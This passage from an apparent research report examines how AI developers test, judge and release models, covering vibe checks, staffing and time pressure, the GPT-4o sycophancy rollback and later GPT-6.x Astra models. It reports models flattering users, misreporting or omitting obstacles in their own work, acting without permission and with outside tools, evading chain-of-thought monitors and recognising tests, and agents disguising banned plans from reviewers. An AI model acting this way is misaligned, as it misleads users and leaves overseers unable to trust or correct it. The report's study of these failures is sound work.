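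So the harm seems to come mainly from letting AI do the part of the task that teaches something. None of these experiments followed people learning to train models, and the randomised ones lasted minutes or days, whereas an engineer develops a feel for training runs over years. Companies' own figures won't provide the missing evidence, because usage data show people applying skills they already have and reveal little about whether new skills are forming (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). Anthropic's 26% could keep rising for years before anyone noticed that junior staff had stopped learning to debug a training run.

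### Who will be able to judge the work

Agents could make knowledge about training much more explicit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to describe its method, data and settings in a short paper before it saw any results. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. Few human teams keep records like that. The OPT-175B engineers wrote their log while trying to keep a failing run going, and nobody asked them to justify each change before they made it.

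Good records would solve part of the problem that Collins found with the laser builders, whose colleagues did not know which details to ask for. But they are useful only to someone who can evaluate them, and there will be a lot to read. The agents produced 1,601 methods. Another model found cheating in 39 of them, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer, so the agents' written explanations are not always honest.

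Honest agents could also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work that repeats the same error throughout. A developer might then rely on that work in its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe to release. This is an argument about future systems, not an observed failure. The rejected papers are mildly reassuring, because the people who read them saw the flaws and even the AI reviewers never approved the final drafts. But both people had spent months on the same question, which may have helped them see the flaws.

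The number of engineers who can judge a training run could shrink even if using AI did nobody any harm. Suppose a company has 40 of them and loses a tenth each year. If agents do all the work that beginners used to learn from, nobody replaces those who leave, and about 24 remain after five years. If agents also triple the work that needs judging, each remaining engineer has about five times as much to judge as before. No developer has published the figures that would show whether this is happening.

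On present evidence, agents are good at making technique explicit and poor at judging whether a result is any good. Relying on them is easiest to justify where people have already built several independent tests, and hardest where the test is an expert's opinion. Nguyen could see that six failed attempts did not prove a detector impossible because he had worked on the problem himself. Someone who had only supervised agents might have accepted the paper. Developers can limit the loss of skill by having junior staff do some training runs themselves and use AI for explanations, though this is slower.

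## Testing, judgement and the decision to release

No model is completely accurate, so developers cannot simply wait for a perfect one. Someone has to choose the tests, decide which scores are high enough, and decide what to do when the scores look good but people who have tried the model are uneasy about it.

### How practitioners judge that a model is ready

Research papers propose many measures of accuracy, robustness and fairness, but rarely specify the score below which a model counts as failing. In the computer-vision study by Balayn and colleagues, practitioners had to decide this for themselves when choosing whether to deploy a hypothetical model or fix it. They all had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations.

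The participants in Balayn and colleagues' study judged subjectively when a model was ready, and they overlooked some kinds of failure. Most did not know the research on debugging machine-learning models, although some of it might have helped them. Balayn and colleagues see a particular need for tools that find faults in a dataset's content and tools that detect brittleness, where a small change in the input makes the model fail.

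Balayn and colleagues nonetheless do not recommend one standard process, because the right checks depend on what the model is for. A 4% error rate is a nuisance in a fruit checkout but could lead to deaths in a pneumonia detector. The study is limited by its use of a hypothetical model with no launch date or users, so participants may have been more or less careful than they are at work.

### Why tests are a poor guide to use

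Engineers who run models in live products don't expect a single test to tell them whether a change is ready for release. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 of these engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. They worked on products such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and financial software. Many of them release a change in stages to a growing share of users, and someone reviews the results and signs off before each new stage, whereas textbooks describe testing a model once on data held back from training. These engineers also keep several test datasets up to date, partly so that the tests cover important groups of users.

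One reason for this caution is that live data keep changing (distribution shift). Another is that the parts of a system affect each other. Shankar and colleagues cite a principle from Google engineers, "changing anything changes everything". For example, changing the default value of one input from 0 to −1 can drastically change how the whole system behaves.

Scale is a further problem for chatbots. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 conversations with it have only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If that many people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot that failed at that rate, 50,000 of them would receive dangerous advice every week. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would cut that to 500, which is still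 enough cases to notice if anyone is looking for them.

Gradual release is easy for a new advertising model, which a company can try on a small fraction of its customers, but when mistakes are dangerous the company may first need extensive simulation. Gradual release also depends on people reacting to what they see. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues about alert fatigue, where monitoring systems raise so many alarms that people stop paying attention. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

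### Vibe checks

Language models are harder to score than image classifiers because many different answers to the same question can be acceptable, so practitioners often begin with a "vibe check", in which they try the model informally and form an impression of its answers. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve of them started with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable. Only three could explain with any clarity what they did during them, as one might expect if the skill is tacit.

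A few practitioners had found ways to make part of their judgement explicit. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and, in a large spreadsheet, marked each line on whether it sounded like a real person when spoken aloud. A researcher on an educational product listed what he liked and disliked in the model's answers and gave the list to a language model as criteria for judging new ones, but made the final decision himself. A data scientist used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers with different prompts and models for users to rate. These methods still depend on taste, but a colleague could repeat them or dispute a particular mark.

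The result of a vibe check also depends on who does it, and expertise does not always help someone judge how a product will seem to other people. One team thought its chatbot was fine until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. Another participant watched people try a voice assistant that sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what she wanted.

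Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should support them instead of replacing them. Their participants had tried the alternatives, and one described standard benchmarks (published sets of test questions) as "bordering on useless" for his product. But the study did not measure whether teams that used vibe checks released better products, so it does not show that the checks work. Most participants also built on other companies' models through an online service, so they had less control over the model than its developer does.

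### When a score does not tell a team what to fix

Test scores can leave a team just as unsure as intuition can. Of the 19 participants, 17 had trouble turning their test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

One participant's company measured "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents supported the chatbot's answers. The team chose this measure partly because people objected to it least. The participant then asked what they should do if the score was 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product if scores were bad. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". A team that has a score but no criterion for acting on it still needs somebody to judge whether to release the product, and that person may not realise they are making that judgement.

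Even a clear failure can be hard to trace. A chatbot's answer depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the system that finds relevant documents and other settings. If six parts each have three reasonable options, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the fault may appear only when two particular options occur together. The woman who found the chatbot patronising had identified a real problem, but the team could not tell from her reaction whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers.

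One data scientist avoided some of this by starting from the things that must not happen. He turned each into a requirement and matched every test to a requirement, so he could tell from a failed test which requirement the product had broken. He also said that when a team finds problems late and has no solution, "everybody just goes: Nope! We're pushing it live". The known faults then stay in the product because nobody wants to pay to fix them.

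### The people who build safety benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built published safety benchmarks, for example on mental health, bias and toxic language. Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' products, although these might seem to offer what individual teams lack, a common standard that outsiders can check. They used records of users' conversations, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

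Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data for later models. One participant thought that a test question is valid only until its author shares it, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. He was the only participant who regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to update theirs, either because new data were hard to get or because nobody had told them whether anyone was using their benchmarks.

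The builders also found it hard to agree on what counts as harm. One organised repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling for mental-health experts, and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. Some participants saw this disagreement as an obstacle to a valid test. Others thought it reflected real differences between communities, which a good test should include.

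How developers handle disagreement over a benchmark's labels affects what its score means. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, in which the developers of 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. They often dealt with it by removing borderline cases, just as the supermarket team lost its photographs of bagged fruit when labellers disagreed about them. A model can then score highly without being tested on any of the questions that divide experts.

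Five people, found mainly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot represent the field. Their testimony is still striking, because people who build benchmarks have more reason than most to think highly of them. The internal tests they prefer suit particular products better, but outsiders can rarely examine those tests.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented conflict between scores and judgement concerns GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder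 and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

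A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share w of the total influence, the frank answer's advantage is

(1 − w)(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.6w

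Training favours frankness as long as w is below one third. If three changes each add 0.12 to w, frankness stays ahead by about 0.13 when only one is made. Making all three raises w to 0.36, which puts flattery slightly ahead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

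Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

| Evidence | What it indicated | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results | Poorly, because none tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it | Poorly, because people often like flattery |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Yes, but nobody clearly named the problem |

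OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress, and they did not usually block a launch. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

The expert testers, whose work OpenAI informally called vibe checks, were experienced model designers. They knew the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, and were also supposed to use their own taste. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on tests did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It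 released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it called the release the wrong decision and admitted that the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

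OpenAI then promised to change how it approves models. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence for them was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

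The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of a system outage. It is unusually candid, but the decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI had also reported how many testers had concerns and how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers were uneasy about every update, ignoring them would have been more reasonable than it now looks.

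A slower release might have limited the damage, since the update reached all users within about a day. But OpenAI had already tested it on a small group, with encouraging results. A further stage that measured only whether users liked the model would probably have produced similar results.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI had many more tests of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's new flagship model, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding, and behaves well in realistic work environments. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

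On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor (The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

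GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect by becoming less "lazy", or more likely to keep going when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope, so someone had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for more finished work. In the statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but gave no score or threshold and did not name the people who had made that judgement.

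The tests had also changed shortly before. In the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) recorded on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend, and had added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. A fair comparison requires running the same version on both models. Test scores are easier to check than people's impressions, but they still need checking: the same day, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

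In November, OpenAI described its procedure more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said that a model needs to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also now requires safety cases. Outsiders can learn from this which bodies can be involved, but not who made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra or whether anyone disagreed.

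In cancelling the release, OpenAI treated bad behaviour as a reason to block a model, as it had promised. But the tests themselves gave bad results in 2026, whereas in 2025 GPT-4o's scores were good and only the testers were uneasy. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had learned to hold back a model because of testers' unease alone. The company had also just paused some training after a series of security incidents, so it had other reasons to be cautious.

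OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary of its safety tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which presumably covers this problem. The model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell, and OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

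GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports about its own work helped to stop its release, but a decline in a similar area did not stop the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference may be justified, because the second decline may have been smaller, or leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. GPT-6.2 Astra also appears to have avoided a general decline in staying within its scope. Its benefits were also large. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed or OpenAI had changed the standard.

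Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the demands on safety rise. This is also a hunch, but the signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests make it more plausible. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in use.

### When a hunch counts as evidence

People who have spent weeks with a model can notice a problem that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-4o's testers vaguely noticed such a problem. Impressions like theirs become more useful if models learn to recognise formal tests. OpenAI's employees now use a new model for practical work before its public release, which gives them a chance to form such impressions. Even thezvi, who criticises OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, considers them good enough when combined with a general sense of the model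 from internal use.

But hunches are inconsistent, as the patronising chatbot and the disagreements among psychiatrists show. They are also hard to audit, because an outsider cannot check a note that a model "felt slightly off". A company could cite its staff's good impression of a model to excuse a bad score. And a manager with a launch date can easily overrule a tester who can't explain what is wrong, particularly if the company has shortened the testing period. The GPT-4o case also makes intuition look more reliable than it is, because people remember the hunch that proved right and nobody publishes a list of the releases that made testers uneasy for no good reason.

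The value of a tester's hunch depends on how often testers object to good updates. If 10 of every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and testers object to 6 of those 10 and to 15% of the 90 good ones (13 or 14), an objection raises the chance of serious sycophancy from 10% to about 31%. If testers instead object to half of the good updates, an objection raises it only to about 12%.

The same reasoning shows why a popular A/B test should not have reassured OpenAI much. In terms of odds, and if the two kinds of evidence are independent,

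odds after = odds before × (h_bad / h_good) × (u_bad / u_good)

Here h_bad and h_good are the chances that testers object to a sycophantic update and to a good one, and u_bad and u_good are the chances that users like each. The prior odds of sycophancy are 1 to 9, and with the more discerning testers the first ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. Users enjoy flattery, so suppose they like 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of good ones. The second ratio is then 1.125, and the odds become 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Users' approval therefore makes sycophancy slightly more likely. OpenAI treated that approval as a reason to discount the testers' concern, but it would be evidence against the concern only if users were less likely to approve of a sycophantic update than a good one.

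To use real numbers in this calculation, a company would need to have each tester write down their impressions before seeing the scores or talking to the others, since people who know a model has done well may dismiss their doubts. The company would later compare these notes with what happened in use, including for updates that nobody objected to. This would show which testers to trust and about what. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so a useful record would take time to build, though smaller updates would add to it faster.

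A hunch also becomes more useful when it leads to a test. A tester who finds a model too agreeable could save the conversations that gave this impression, and the team could turn them into a measurement. For instance, it could ask the model about each of 400 mediocre essays twice, once presenting it as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Suppose the old version praises 55% of the essays when they are presented as the user's and 50% when they are presented as a stranger's, a gap of 5 points. If the new version praises 85% and 50%, the gap is 35 points, with a standard error of about 3. A manager would find that result much harder to dismiss than a feeling that the model is slightly off.

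The essays might show no difference, either because the tester's hunch was wrong or because the test missed what the tester had noticed. A second tester who has not heard about the problem could then try the model. If that person picks out the same conversations, the concern deserves more weight, even though nobody has measured it.

None of this helps if the company releases the update before anyone can investigate. One workable rule would let a specific objection delay a release for a few days while the team builds a test, without giving any tester a permanent veto. With the more discerning testers in the example, a company would delay about 20 of every 100 updates and catch 6 of the 10 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm bad updates and delays do, and a company can decide this before it has a particular launch to defend.

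## Incentives, time pressure and staffing

Testing whether bonuses, deadlines or short staffing make models worse would require giving many engineers the same job under different conditions and comparing what they built. Researchers at Columbia University ran an experiment of this kind in 2019, but they varied only the data, the advice and the incentives, not the deadline.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

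Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most were taking a course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years.

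The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups:

| Group | Training data | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a biased sample |

The researchers also randomly varied the incentives for good performance within each group. They then used every program to predict the test scores of 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. Some applications differed only in the person's gender, so any difference between the predictions for them had to come from gender.

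The biased sample contained people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. Suppose men and women are equally good, and half of each group scores 280 and half scores 220. If the sample has four high-scoring men for every low-scoring one, and four low-scoring women for every high-scoring one, the men in it average 268 and the women 232. A program trained on this sample will learn a 36-point gap that does not exist in the population.

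Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives. The researchers argue that this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. If so, a company that saves money by using worse data also gets less effort from its engineers, and bonuses for accuracy will do less to increase that effort.

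The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mostly by making their errors less erratic. The average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If a program underrates women by 10 points on average, and the standard deviation of its errors is 20 points, the average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. Halving the standard deviation reduces it to 100 + 100 = 200. The program is then much more accurate, but it still underrates women by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

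Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their programs, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and produced worse programs than engineers who had only received the reminder. Because the engineers chose whether to use the method, those who did may have been better programmers to begin with. Still, the result suggests that a company can circulate a clear document without passing on the skill it describes.

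The experiment also bears on whom to hire. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But two men tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's errors were much less alike. This matters when a team averages its members' predictions. If each program's errors have a variance v and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the averaged errors is

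v(1 + r) / 2

If two programs' errors each have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging their predictions lowers the variance to 75. If the errors are uncorrelated, it falls to 50. A mixed team could therefore make better predictions even if its members are no less biased than anyone else.

This trial is the clearest evidence that working conditions change what engineers build, because it assigned engineers to those conditions at random. It is less informative about today's frontier developers because most participants were early in their careers and it measured error and bias in a small program, not harm in use. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) also registered the trial as running from May 2019 to January 2020, before engineers had AI assistants that could explain the correction method or apply it for them.

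### How companies rank responsible-AI work

Most other evidence comes from asking people about their jobs. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 surveys and 26 workshops, with some using more than one method. In three, researchers observed and questioned people as they worked, and two used controlled experiments.

Some things have improved. Before 2022, practitioners often told researchers that they had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public complaint. In studies since 2023, more of them describe regular tests, specialist jobs and software tools adapted to their own products. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take AI ethics more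 seriously.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams set the timetable and budget, and the people who check for bias or privacy problems have to work with what is left, so their checks are often superficial. Companies assign software engineers to the main model first, so few are available for testing. When a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch, managers tend to resist it. Some practitioners move to better-funded work. Those who stay take on tasks outside their own jobs, which they often blame for burnout.

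Shortages of time and money also keep useful knowledge out of a project. In two of the studies, practitioners tried to involve outside specialists in evaluating a model but gave up because the timetables did not match and the budget was too small. The same could happen at the hospital with the chest-scan models. A radiographer might need only ten minutes to explain the mark in the corner of the X-rays, but someone has to arrange that meeting before the launch.

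Companies in finance, healthcare and recruitment often formally require fairness testing, but Deng and colleagues found that they rarely assign people with the expertise to do it. Start-ups have even fewer resources to spare than large companies, because many are struggling to survive.

The figure of 120 papers does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible-AI work. Many of the participants do this work themselves, and people in most jobs think their own department deserves more money. Only nine of the papers included anyone from Asia. The complaints are still hard to dismiss, because they recur over six years and some concern plain facts, such as who sets the timetable. Interviews cannot show how many more failures the resulting models had.

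### What a shorter test misses

The effect of testing time is easier to calculate. If a fault appears in 1 of every 500 sessions with a model, the chance that it appears at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

Five testers who each run 12 sessions a day complete 300 in a working week. The table shows how the chance of finding the fault depends on the time available. The last column shows the chance if the testers are tired or inexperienced and recognise the fault only half the times it appears.

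| Time | Sessions | Fault found if testers always recognise it | Fault found if testers recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 300 | 45% | 26% |
| 3 weeks | 900 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 weeks | 3,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

Cutting the tests from ten weeks to one reduces the probability of seeing the fault from near certainty to slightly under 50%. Tester fatigue matters much more in the short test, because testers may get only one chance to see the fault.

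A short test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. After n sessions without a fault, testers can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1 in 100 after 300 sessions and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

Software can run 3,000 sessions in much less than ten weeks, so the number of days doesn't fully measure how thorough a test was. But people still need time to notice faults that no automated test covers.

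Time also affects how well testers can measure a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025 and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR said it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A hurried test for dangerous capabilities is likely to make a model look safer than it is.

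### Days instead of weeks

METR was not the only evaluator given little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

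The problem had spread by July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also describes how outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, which slows even automated testing. If the cap allows 100 sessions a day and four groups share it equally, each group gets 125 sessions in five days. A group would then have about a 22% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 in 500 sessions.

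Cost also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder test of hacking ability, in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One frontier developer suggested that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet.

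Testers have an interest in asking for more time and money, but they also have a reason not to complain, because the companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. He thinks this dependence leads to the short deadlines and limited access. If he is right, public complaints probably understate the problem.

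Some dangers arise before a model is released, so more time before release would not deal with them. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should begin testing earlier because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would also relieve some of the pressure in the last few days before a launch, when a bad result hurts the company most.

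### Long hours and tired people

Top researchers and executives at the biggest AI laboratories regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*. Many said the pace had worn them down, but they repeatedly said they chose these hours, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained that she and her colleagues have many good ideas and know they are competing against time.

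Not everyone describes the long hours as a choice. In BBC interviews that TechSpot summarised, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major pushes could mean working more than 90 hours a week for weeks. A former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described crisis meetings and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Neither company responded to the BBC. In a workplace like that, asking for another week to investigate a vague worry could feel risky.

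AI tools have not necessarily made the work lighter. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes a US technology company whose employees took on more work because AI made it seem possible. According to Willison, the study covered 200 employees from April to December 2025. Employees wrote code by hand while an AI model wrote an alternative version, or ran several agents at once. Some engineers also had to help colleagues whose AI-written software was incomplete, according to Scientific American. Ranganathan and Ye warn that this growing workload can lead to fatigue, worse decisions and lower-quality work. They did not measure the effect of fatigue on quality by comparing the error rates of tired and rested engineers.

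An experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025) suggests that overworked people are more likely to miss errors when the results look as expected. They gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, and randomised whether a particular simple mistake would produce an expected or a surprising result. Applicants who made the mistake were almost 20% more likely to find it when the result was surprising. For example, that would mean catching nearly 60 of 100 such mistakes instead of 50.

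This supports what practitioners told Mothilal and colleagues about checking a model only when its score looked odd. It also implies that a team that expects its model to be safe will look harder for mistakes in a test the model fails than in one it passes, so more of the remaining mistakes will make the model look safer than it is. Ferman and Finamor did not vary the time available, but a deadline would probably make the imbalance worse, since checking a result that looks fine is the easiest job to skip.

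### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of the report, sources blamed both tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worries about how fast the technology was spreading and improving. The Ukrainian news site Babel adds that four people mentioned the testing deadlines.

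The institute is part of the British government and has no model to sell. But it tests companies' models before release, so their deadlines can limit its time for testing, even though it doesn't share in their profits. Labellers are in a similar position when a client cuts the time for each task.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar stress. One person at DeepMind said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task, and that many colleagues were leaving or taking sick leave for their mental health. In Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a former employee of the institute also blamed the common belief in the field that one is working on the world's most important problem, which can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

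*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that posing as a malicious user can damage red-teamers' mental health, and that employers should treat this as a workplace safety issue.

These reports show that hiring more people would only partly solve burnout. More staff would relieve someone exhausted by deadlines, but not someone who believes the product is dangerous and expects their employer to release it anyway. The reports don't show how common burnout is or whether any particular fault went uncorrected because of it.

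### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies often cite competitors to explain their deadlines. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

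The case for this condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if another is about to build the same thing. If Anthropic pauses for a time P and its nearest competitor is a time L behind, the pause delays the arrival of such a model by

min(P, L)

Suppose Anthropic needs to pause for six months to finish its safeguards. If it has a lead of eight months, it will still be ahead afterwards. If its lead is only one month, the pause delays the dangerous model by just that month, because a competitor then builds one. Anthropic spends the other five months behind a company that may be less careful, and loses money and influence that it could have used for safety.

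This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it covers only how soon the first dangerous model arrives. A pause would also prevent any harm from Anthropic's own model, and two unsafe models are probably more dangerous than one. The formula treats the competitor's speed as fixed, but a competitor might slow down if Anthropic were no longer close behind, or speed up because Anthropic had given up its pledge.

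The condition is also weak in practice because it doesn't require Anthropic to pause when competition is closest, which is when staff are most likely to be rushed and tests cut short. A company that wants to continue also has an incentive to judge its lead to be small.

AI developers can pause work despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though it did so after security incidents and bad test results, not because of an earlier pledge. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX AI supported slowing the development of the most powerful models. Days before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the rush towards superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. But Babel points out that the three companies had no concrete plan for slowing down. It was unclear how anyone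 would check compliance with an agreement, or whether the agreement would break competition law.

### When reliability pays

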